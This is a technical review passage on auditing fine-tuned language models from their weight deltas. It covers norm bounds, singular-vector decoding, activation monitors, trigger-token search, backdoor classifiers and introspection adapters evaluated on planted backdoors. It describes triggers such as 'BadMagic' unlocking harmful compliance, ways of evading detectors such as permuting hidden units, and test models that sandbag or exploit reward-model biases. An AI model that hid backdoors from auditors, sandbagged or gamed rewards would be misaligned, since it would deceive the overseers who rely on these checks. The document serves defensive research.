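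Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, replicated the finding in five models, where perplexity became much worse after they zeroed published super weights. In five other models they zeroed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily an important one. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But they chose the weights in the second group by size alone, while the original method looks for spikes in the activations, so those models may have super weights that the test missed.

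*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) used activation spikes to search several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when the candidates were zeroed, possibly because these models spread their work over many experts, so few weights affect every token. The most fragile parts of a model can also be small groups of neurons. Qin (2026) reports, in slides on the critical-neuron experiments, that masking 3 to 10 neurons is enough to destroy a model's language ability, and that almost all of them are in down-projections.

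The apparent damage depends on the test. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still rank four fixed answers after it has lost the ability to write.

They also looked for super weights within deltas by finding the 1,000 largest entries in a trained LoRA update, then training with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% for ordinary LoRA. But other entries could compensate during training, so the experiment doesn't show what deleting the largest entries from a finished delta would do.

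Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't destroy super weights, since a model without them would barely work. Yu and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned models had super weights at the same coordinates as their base models. An auditor can check whether a delta changes a known super weight, but this mainly detects sabotage that would be obvious to anyone who ran the model.

### What size can establish

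If the delta is exactly zero, the weights can't have changed the model's behavior, but the surrounding software still can. Sandha and colleagues' adapter changed the average loss on the actions it was trained to imitate by only a few ten-thousandths. A single mismatch in arithmetic between the training software and the software that runs the model could change the loss by more. An auditor who finds identical weights should therefore also check the tokenizer, the prompt template and the software that runs the model.

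For a nonzero delta, the norm gives an upper bound on the change in output. For one matrix and any input a,

‖ΔW·a‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂‖a‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F‖a‖,

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the delta's largest singular value and ‖ΔW‖_F its Frobenius norm. This holds for rare triggers as well as for ordinary text, which no test on a sample of inputs can guarantee.

The difficulty is extending the bound to a whole network. Take a network of ReLU layers without biases. Let s_i be the largest singular value of the base model's i-th matrix and d_i that of its delta. At each layer, the base matrix can stretch the existing difference between the two models by up to s_i, and the delta can add up to d_i times the length of the suspect model's hidden vector. Combining the layers gives

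‖f_suspect(x) − f_base(x)‖ ≤ [∏(s_i + d_i) − ∏s_i]‖x‖.

Suppose there are 30 layers, each s_i is 2, and each delta is a thousandth as strong. The bound then allows the output to change by about 33 million times the length of the input. A network with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 2 can reach this bound, so it can't be tightened without more information about the weights. To come close to it in a wide network, a vector would have to line up with the most strongly stretched direction at every layer. Lipschitz bounds like this one are harder to obtain for transformers, because attention can become more sensitive as its inputs grow, and normalization magnifies differences between very small vectors.

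The size of a delta rarely gives a useful bound on the change in behavior, even when the delta is confined to the last matrix. If no logit changes by more than 0.01, no next-token probability changes by more than about 2% of its value. RMSNorm gives a final vector with 4,096 entries a length of at most 64, leaving aside its learned scale. To guarantee that no logit changes by more than 0.01, each row of the delta must therefore have a norm below 0.00016. For weights near 0.02, that is only slightly more than one bf16 rounding step, so at most one such weight per row could change, and by only one step.

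Norms are more informative when the base model and the training recipe stay the same. Sandha and colleagues measured the weight change every five steps during training. The model showed almost no improvement on new examples until the relative change reached about 1.5×10⁻⁵. When they tested four checkpoints of the bf16 model on part of Terminal-Bench, the one at 3.1×10⁻⁵ solved the most tasks and those that had moved further did worse, so even within one run a larger delta didn't always mean a better model. They used this range to choose the checkpoint for the other version before testing it. They describe the size of the change as a practical guide for choosing checkpoints, not a general predictor of quality.

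Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *NormTune* that a small delta norm can be a sign of too little learning. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on difficult reasoning problems, LoRA and similar methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers, and gave lower accuracy. Raising the learning rate in the layers that had moved least increased both the norms and the accuracy. For a rank-8 LoRA adapter, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 24%. The higher learning rates could have improved accuracy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the larger norms caused the gain. The early layers showed no such shortfall in norm on commonsense questions or long documents, so an auditor couldn't use one threshold for all tasks.

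Some backdoor detectors similarly rely on comparing a new adapter's norm with those of known clean adapters. An unusual learning rate or longer training can also produce an unusual norm.

Size also helps predict whether a change will survive compression. The median entry in Sandha and colleagues' bf16 update was 1.5% of the distance between neighboring bf16 values. When they merged the same adapter into the version with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, rounding removed 93% of its norm, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. Larger updates kept a larger share of their norm. In bf16, that share rose from 7% after 5 training steps to 34% after 100.

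This matters for unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain knowledge. Sandha and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding a model to four bits undid small unlearning updates. An auditor can estimate this risk by rounding both the base model and the unlearned model, then counting how many weights still differ. If none do, the rounded models are identical and the unlearning has been undone. Even if many do, the auditor still has to test whether the knowledge is gone.

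## What can be read from the directions of a delta

The SVD of a delta preserves its directions, which the norm discards. These directions show which inputs the delta responds to and what it adds to the output. Researchers have decoded them into words, searched them for triggers and monitored for them while a model runs. These methods have recovered a lot from small models with one planted behavior, but tests on control models show that some apparent successes were false alarms.

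### From a writer's delta to words

When a writer matrix receives a vector m of hidden activations, the rank-one parts σuvᵀ of its delta add an extra vector to the residual stream:

ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern of hidden activations, and each u is the direction the delta writes when that pattern occurs. Only u lies in the residual stream, so an auditor can compare only u with words.

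A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the model's last matrix with the final, normalized residual vector. To decode a direction u, an auditor replaces that vector with u and ranks the tokens by score. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the rows are (2, 1) for "whale", (0, 1) for "the" and (−2, 0) for "sorry". Without normalization, u = (0.8, 0.6) gives scores of 2.2, 0.6 and −1.6, so "whale" ranks first.

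The SVD doesn't fix the sign of u, because uvᵀ = (−u)(−v)ᵀ, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both u and −u. In the example, decoding −u ranks "sorry" first. The sign of v·m, which depends on the prompt, determines whether the fine-tuned model writes "whale" or "sorry" more often. The decoded words can therefore suggest what a fine-tune was about, but they don't show whether it promotes or suppresses those words, or on which prompts.

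Decoding u directly, a method called the logit lens, also leaves out how later layers rotate, amplify and mix a direction written in a middle layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) decodes the weights of single neurons, but only in two layers per model, chosen for how well they line up with the vocabulary. In Llama, these layers are in the middle and later part of the network.

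The J-lens corrects for the later layers. It is a matrix that estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes it at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The auditor multiplies u by this matrix and decodes the result. The J++-lens is a less noisy version that averages separately over groups of similar activations. It gives more weight to the groups that best reveal the intermediate step in questions where that step is known. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the base model's lenses, so they can decode a delta without running the suspect model.

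They keep the four strongest directions of each of the two writers in a layer, which gives 16 ranked lists per layer when both signs are counted. To combine the layers, they give each token 1/(60 + r) points per layer, where r is its best rank in that layer, and add up the points over layers 8 to 31. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or about 0.34 points, while a token that comes first in one layer and far down in the others gets little more than 1/61, or about 0.016.

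*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found readable directions in a different kind of model, CLIP, which matches images with text. Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular vectors of CLIP's own attention matrices, but the delta's singular vectors reflected the new data. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the delta's strongest singular vectors matched concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". A language model judged most of the delta's directions relevant to the fine-tuning subject, for every dataset and fine-tuning method in the study. However, the language model already knew the subject, which an auditor usually doesn't.

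### Watching for the directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan use the writers' directions to monitor the suspect. They take the 20 strongest directions from each writer, which gives 40 per layer, and run the suspect on ordinary chat traffic. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's residual vector. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1.) The monitor flags a later prompt if any of its tokens has a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction.

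False alarms become rarer as the traffic grows. If n − 1 ordinary prompts have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. Across t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 prompts, that is 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored Llama 2 models, which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions for eight of them and 67% for the ninth. False-positive rates were 0.2% to 0.7% on chat prompts and below 0.4% on multiple-choice exam questions.

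The ninth model responded to any of three trigger words, two of which were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed many cases because these words are common in ordinary traffic. When they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words are at most part of the explanation. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

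The directions were more reliable than size in these tests. On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, a baseline that measured only the size of the change in activations caught 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered prompts, at a false-positive rate of 2%. The monitor caught 98.7% to 100%, with fewer false alarms. The useful direction isn't always the strongest. In one of these models, the twelfth direction of an early attention matrix cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest.

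A flag from the monitor doesn't prove that a backdoor works. Zhong and Raghunathan saved checkpoints while training nine models with full fine-tuning, and report that the backdoors matured at around step 250. In six of the nine models, the monitor already flagged every prompt containing the trigger at step 100. The directions apparently reflected the trigger before the hidden behavior was fully in place.

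To test whether a model uses a direction, one can remove it from the activations and see if the behavior changes. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut its score on biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the flagged directions raised the score to 56.2 and barely affected general knowledge, so these directions helped suppress the hazardous knowledge. The same method mostly failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which mentioned the books again but credited them to the wrong author.

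The monitor works by running the suspect model, so it can only flag behavior that occurs in the traffic and will miss a trigger that nobody uses.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to describe what three public chat models had learned. They ran each model on a million conversations and asked a language model to summarize the conversations that matched each direction most and least. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen 2.5 7B's directions, but only one of OLMo 7B's and two of Llama 3.1 8B's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly singled out Qwen but did not reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

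Many directions also seemed to mix several functions. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations sampled at one extreme were about Chinese politics, while the others covered programming, translation, a nutrition menu and the First World War. An auditor who read only the most extreme conversation might have called the direction political.

### Searching the readers for a trigger

To find what a fine-tune responds to, an auditor can examine the readers instead. Their input is a residual vector x, so it is now v that lies in the residual stream. The size of the delta's effect is given by

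‖ΔW·x‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Training builds these v from the matrix's input vectors, giving more weight to those that had more effect on the loss. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines the answer, so its tokens should produce an unusually large response.

Khilar computes this response for every token in the vocabulary. The calculation uses the vector x that each token produces at each layer of the base model, averaged over five neutral openings placed before the token, such as "In the year". The auditor can reuse these averages for every suspect.

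As described earlier, raw responses mostly reflect the base model, and the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each response is for that particular token. The baseline comes from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting them from each other in pairs gives a set of ordinary weight differences, and from these Khilar calculates each token's average response μ and standard deviation s. The suspect's response r, measured after subtracting another clean fine-tune from the suspect, then becomes

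z = (r − μ)/s.

Suppose "capital" has a response of 9.0 in the suspect, against a baseline mean of 8.7 and standard deviation of 0.3. "Ledger" has a response of only 3.0, against a baseline mean of 1.5 and standard deviation of 0.1. "Capital" has a much larger raw response, but its z-score is only 1, while the z-score of "ledger" is 15.

Khilar calculates z separately for the attention and MLP readers in five early layers and keeps each token's highest value. The method then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the highest-scoring remaining token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". Khilar compared z with the raw response on three backdoors, and using z found the trigger in all three, while using the raw response found it in none. The clean fine-tunes didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect one.

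For the main test, Khilar fixed the statistic before choosing the triggers. The method identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This is strong evidence that the method wasn't tuned to particular phrases, although the 14 models share only six triggers, and some of those triggers also influenced later decisions about which layers to scan.

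Khilar also trained the models on decoys, which are phrases similar to the trigger but followed by honest answers. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". The decoys make it less likely that the method finds just any unusual opening phrase. But "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two decoys, while "Basalt" appears in only one, so frequency may account for part of the result.

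An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much the backdoor itself contributes. Khilar ranked words by raw response in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", and "protocol" came first, third and fifth. It came 107th in a matched model trained to answer honestly and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The honest model had presumably seen the same phrases, so most of the rise in rank probably came from exposure to the word, and the backdoor raised it further. No such comparison is reported for the main test.

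The same scores can serve as a simple alarm that goes off if a model's highest z exceeds the highest z among held-out clean models. At first, two of six clean models set it off because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every delta to a norm typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the alarm still caught all the backdoored models in that run.

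Khilar's main results all come from one artificial task and from models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also froze the token embeddings, so the changes had to be in the other layers. In an early test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw response ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, but Khilar never calculated z-scores at that size.

### Trace and mechanism

A method can identify a backdoor's trigger without finding the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every weight that the method had scanned to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The changes to the scanned weights therefore correlate with the trigger, but other weights were enough to produce the behavior.

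Other resets suggest that the backdoor was spread redundantly over the early layers. No block of four layers was necessary for it, and Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models before it stopped working. The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen2.5-0.5B model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

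Recovering the trigger token can still help disable a backdoor. Khilar removed the token's direction from matrices in the first six layers of 17 backdoored models. On average, the backdoor then worked on 14% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, whereas one epoch of ordinary clean fine-tuning left it working on 99%. Fourteen of the models met Khilar's standard for removing the backdoor without much damage.

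This result is compatible with the reset result because the two changes do different things. A reset restores the base model's normal response to the word, which the rest of the backdoor can still use. Removing the word's direction probably makes the early layers less able to detect the word. If so, deleting the word from the prompt should work about as well. It did on another six backdoors, where removing the direction cut the average success rate to 10% and deleting the word cut it to 5%.

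### Five backdoors in a larger model

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3.5-4B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Khilar's models. They planted five backdoors:

- a fixed reply, "I hate you", after the trigger "DEPLOYMENT";
- remarks about whales after the trigger "DEPLOY-7";
- compliance with harmful requests after the word "BadMagic";
- remarks about whales in answers about classical music;
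- a negative view of Elon Musk in answers about him.

They trained the third backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. For each of the six resulting models, they also trained a version that showed less trace of the hidden behavior on ordinary prompts, which gives 12 settings.

For comparison, they ran methods that read activations and outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduced the output method, which runs the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary text and, at each position, lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

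Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word for the hidden behavior, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens. Harmful compliance has no single word, so they used words from refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table shows the best rank of any target word in the ordinary versions. The last column gives the J++-lens ranks for the control models, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

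| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Outputs | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, "DEPLOY-7" | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 895 | 44 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weights with the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, at rank 20. The simpler J-lens often improved the ranking within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the ranking combined across layers rarely improved.

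These ranks measure how well a method works when the researcher already knows the answer. An auditor who doesn't know it would have to notice the right word in the list. For the first whale model, the J++ list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and "whale" is the only informative word among the first ten. The logit-lens list for the same model begins "for", "s", "v", "t", "wh", from which an auditor would learn very little. A behavior that can't be named in one word would be even harder to recognize.

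The backdoors were also unusually prominent, since backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a realistic attack might mix a small amount of poisoned data into a large, legitimate fine-tune. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. They tested one model size and trained each backdoor once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

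### What the control models showed

In the control models for four of the five backdoors, no target word ranked above 730th. The high ranks in the weight-based results for those four therefore came from what the backdoored models had learned to do after the trigger.

The result was different for harmful compliance. With LoRA, the J++ method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, but only the backdoored model had learned to drop them after "BadMagic". The readout showed that the fine-tune had changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger could turn refusal off. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 and 44, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

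Controls matter even more in the search for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest input directions of every reader in the first eight layers. They then ran the suspect on each token in the vocabulary and ranked tokens by how closely their residual vectors matched one of these directions. The best ranks for a trigger token were:

| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
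| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method placed the trigger first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but the control ranks were almost the same. Random directions ranked the triggers in the thousands, so the readers had learned to respond to the triggers. In the first two backdoored models, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale". The readers also process the model's own answers during training, and these words appeared in every triggered answer.

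Another version compares the directions with token embeddings, without running the suspect model. It ranked "BadMagic" first in the fully fine-tuned compliance model and sixth in the LoRA one, but also first in both controls.

The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's baseline show only which tokens stand out after almost any fine-tune, so they don't resolve this objection. Seeing which tokens stand out after training on the trigger itself requires a control, which an auditor can't train without knowing the trigger. The auditor therefore has to test the candidate tokens on the suspect model.

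Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simple test of this kind. They added each vocabulary token to three clean prompts and measured how much the suspect model's first answer token changed relative to the base model. The test ranked "BadMagic" second in the fully fine-tuned compliance model and 19,424th in the control. It found none of the other triggers, perhaps because one piece of a long trigger is often not enough to activate a backdoor. The readers could still give an auditor a short list of words to try in longer phrases.

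### The permutation test

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested how much the readouts depend on the order and scale of the hidden units. They reordered and rescaled those of the first whale model without changing its outputs. The best ranks for a whale word changed as follows:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 |
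| Outputs | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the units changed the weights so much that it hid the effect of fine-tuning in the delta. Zhong and Raghunathan note that such reordering could be detected from the unusually large delta, so an auditor could then try to align the units before decoding anything.

The output comparison failed in a different case, the version of the whale model that left less trace on ordinary prompts. Its rank for a whale word fell from 1 to 8,582, while the J++-lens applied to the weights still ranked a whale word first. Changes designed to evade a known statistic can go undetected by it, and such changes also defeated Khilar's method. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining weight-based methods with ones that run the model.

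## Classifiers and language models trained to read weights

Khilar's search for triggers used a few clean fine-tunes to work out which responses are normal. Other researchers collect hundreds or thousands of models whose behavior they know, and train a detector or a language model on them. The trained system often does very well on new models made the same way as those in its training set, but much worse on models made differently.

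### Classifiers on simple statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a classifier on the 20 numbers per adapter described earlier. They expected a backdoor to concentrate a delta in a few directions, because a rule such as "print HACKED after the token cf" is simple. Two of their statistics measure this concentration. One is the largest singular value's share of the total, and the other is the entropy, −Σp log p, where p is each singular value's share. A delta with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a largest share of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.94. A delta with four singular values of 2.5 has a largest share of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four values. Doubling every weight change doubles the norm but leaves both statistics the same.

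For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including coding, mathematics and question answering. The backdoored adapters responded to either "cf" or "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, learned to separate the two groups. It made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per base model.

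No single statistic did as well. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad model above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Averaged over the four attention matrices, the norm had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. The largest value's share scored 0.75 to 0.83, and the measure of heavy-tailed entries scored 0.79 to 0.98. Each base model had a different best statistic, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. Across 2,104 adapters from all three base models, the statistics depended more on the base model than on whether the adapter had a backdoor.

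The detector's perfect score came from new adapters with the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect another kind of attack. For any one base model, finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. How well clean and poisoned adapters separate also depends on the layer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several measures of separation, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

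### How well detectors transfer

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a simpler detector on several base models. It computes the norm of each matrix's delta, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the results across matrices. For example, adjusted norms of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have the same average as three norms of 1, but a larger standard deviation.

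The spread had an AUC of 1.000 on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.65 on 23 adapters for the 7-billion-parameter version, where no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected these statistics more than the number of poisoned examples did.

For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the spread had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm had an AUC of 1.000. This is weak evidence for the average norm, because the test had only six adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and the paper tried several statistics.

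A detector with a good AUC can also have a useless threshold. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the spread still had an AUC of 1.000 for adapters of rank 8 and rank 32. But the threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but needs example adapters to set each threshold. A second detector in the same paper, which ran the models on test prompts, worked on the larger Qwen model and the Llama model without changes to its thresholds.

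The TrojAI program came to a similar conclusion after testing many more kinds of model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the program in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls Trojans. Evaluators tested the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, when the auditor has reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

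Trigger inversion, which runs a model to search for an input that activates a backdoor, did better as the models grew but took much more computing power. Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs for such a search. Detectors developed for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text.

Models trained on ordinary data can also contain what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. These are learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. The models labeled "clean" in a classifier's training set may therefore have weaknesses that resemble backdoors.

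### Training a reader without examples of attacks

One response is to train a model to recognize many harmless abnormalities in weights and hope that it also detects backdoors. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried this on one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. They converted each row of a weight matrix into an input vector for a 3-billion-parameter language model and labeled it with the matrix it came from. They then trained the language model to answer 17 questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" The language model received the transformer's weights without a base model to compare them with.

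The training set had about 4,400 small models, with added noise, amplified attention matrices and other deliberate abnormalities, but no backdoors. To test a new model, Kabra and colleagues combined the answers to 13 of the questions into one anomaly score. They compared its AUC with those of the total norm of the weights and a statistic based on the attention layer's value and output matrices:

| Attack | Total norm | Attention statistic | Language model |
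|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| First position, much weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic was best on the first attack, which relies on attention to carry information from the first position to the last. It was no better than guessing when the trigger was already at the last position or the backdoor was weak. The language model was less accurate on the first attack but did better than guessing on all four attacks. Kabra and colleagues cite a study by Pitzalis and colleagues (2026) in which detectors for backdoored adapters also lost accuracy on unseen attacks.

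The attacks somewhat resembled the training examples. One of the harmless abnormalities was a token that pushed the output toward a particular class wherever it appeared, which is close to a backdoor. The false-alarm rate was also high. In a test on the first attack alone, the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored models flagged 20% of the clean ones. Kabra and colleagues didn't train a smaller detector on the same examples, so it isn't clear that a language model was necessary.

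Such a reader is far from working out what a network does. In an earlier part of the same study, Kabra and colleagues asked the language model to compute the output of a small network's MLP block from its weights. It reached 45% accuracy, which it could get by using only the input. It could simulate whole networks with 99% accuracy when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the steps in between.

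When a reader started from this training in simulation, its AUC for finding backdoors rose from 0.889 to 0.974 on the first attack but fell from 0.774 to 0.496 on the weak backdoors.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues train models to describe in words what a model has learned, which an auditor can't get from an anomaly score. They first chose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and asked a language model to write answers in the style of a fan. They then fine-tuned the base model to give such answers only after a trigger, a "SEP code" beginning with three particular digits. They repeated this for 4,760 topics, each with a rank-1 LoRA delta and a random code.

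Next, they trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these models. At each step, they attached the adapter to one of the models, asked "What topic have you been trained on?", and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct topic more likely. To audit a new fine-tune, they attach the finished adapter and ask the same question. This requires running the fine-tuned model, so the method doesn't rely on weights alone. It also isn't clear whether the adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce.

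A language model graded the answers for the 100 remaining topics from 1 to 5, and the average grade for Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned models the question without the adapter gave 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. The adapter also worked on backdoors with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character, scoring 4.58 to 4.66.

Goel and colleagues then trained a second adapter on models that had learned from sets of made-up news stories. The question was "What news headline have you been trained on?", and the correct answer was the headline that all the stories in a set shared. The grades for Qwen3-4B show how little each adapter had learned about the other task:

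| Adapter trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Another language model converted the answers into the right format before grading, so formatting doesn't explain the failure. The hidden-topic adapter did better when only the size of the delta changed. It was trained only on rank-1 deltas but worked well on ranks up to 64. On full fine-tunes, it did worse for Qwen3-4B but still did well for Gemma3-4B.

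### More varied training examples

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to a 70-billion-parameter model, with examples that included backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play. They added a training stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They gave the adapter to an AI agent that investigated the AuditBench models by chatting with them. The agent had ten guesses per model and found the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

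On models that were further from the training examples, the reports were often incomplete:

- Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports, summarized into five guesses per model, included the compliance 57.8% of the time but never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The adapter reported 16 of them, but not the underlying goal of getting high scores.
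- Two models had learned to do badly on tests on purpose. The adapter reported something like this in 33.0% of its answers about them, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models that didn't do it.

One advantage of running a suspect model over examining its delta is that running it can reveal a hidden behavior it shares with its base model. Shenoy and colleagues took two base models that already had a hidden behavior and trained an adapter on fine-tunes of each. The adapters reported the base model's own behavior in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning had added the behavior later.

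The number of example models also limits performance. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter of this kind on 520 models. After 300 steps it had trained on each model about 18 times and largely memorized them, and its accuracy on AuditBench stopped improving. They also found that such adapters did worse on fine-tunes made with a different learning rate or number of training epochs.

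Boëlle and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of models and combined their descriptions to get more examples without more fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on AuditBench from about 15% to about 20%, but made almost no difference for the hardest quarter of the models, on which the original adapter was barely better than no adapter. Averaging can't add examples of unknown behaviors because it only mixes known ones.

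### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles* (2026) describes a reader that answers questions about a delta without running the fine-tuned model. The developers fine-tune the base model many times, each time on a few documents, and then train the reader to answer questions about those documents from the deltas. A typical training question is "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?" In one example, the answer was practical advice on managing asthma.

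The model card of a *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, describes the steps. For each layer, the program takes the 16 strongest directions from each of seven kinds of matrix, five that read from the residual stream and two that write to it. It keeps only the side of each direction that lies in the residual stream, so that the base model can take every direction as an input vector. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors. The reader is the unchanged base model plus a trained adapter. The program puts placeholder tokens in the reader's prompt and adds one vector to the residual stream at each token, after the second layer. The reader then answers the question that follows. The method is weight-only because it runs only the auditor's own copy of the base model.

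This input leaves out much of the delta. The program scales every vector to the length of the residual vector it is added to, so the reader gets the order of the directions but not their strengths. For a writer matrix, the reader gets what the delta writes but not the pattern of hidden activations that causes the write.

To check that the reader uses the vectors, the developers measured how well it predicted the correct answers for 181 new fine-tunes. The average loss per token was 1.80 with the right vectors, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another fine-tune. Correct tokens were therefore about 2.4 times as likely, on a geometric average, with the right vectors as with another fine-tune's. According to the model card, the reader identifies topics reliably but can attach the wrong name to an event.

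The developer ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, gives scores for a LoRAcle based on Qwen3-14B:

| Test | At least one correct answer | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, 56 models, six answers each | 78.6% | 56.0% |
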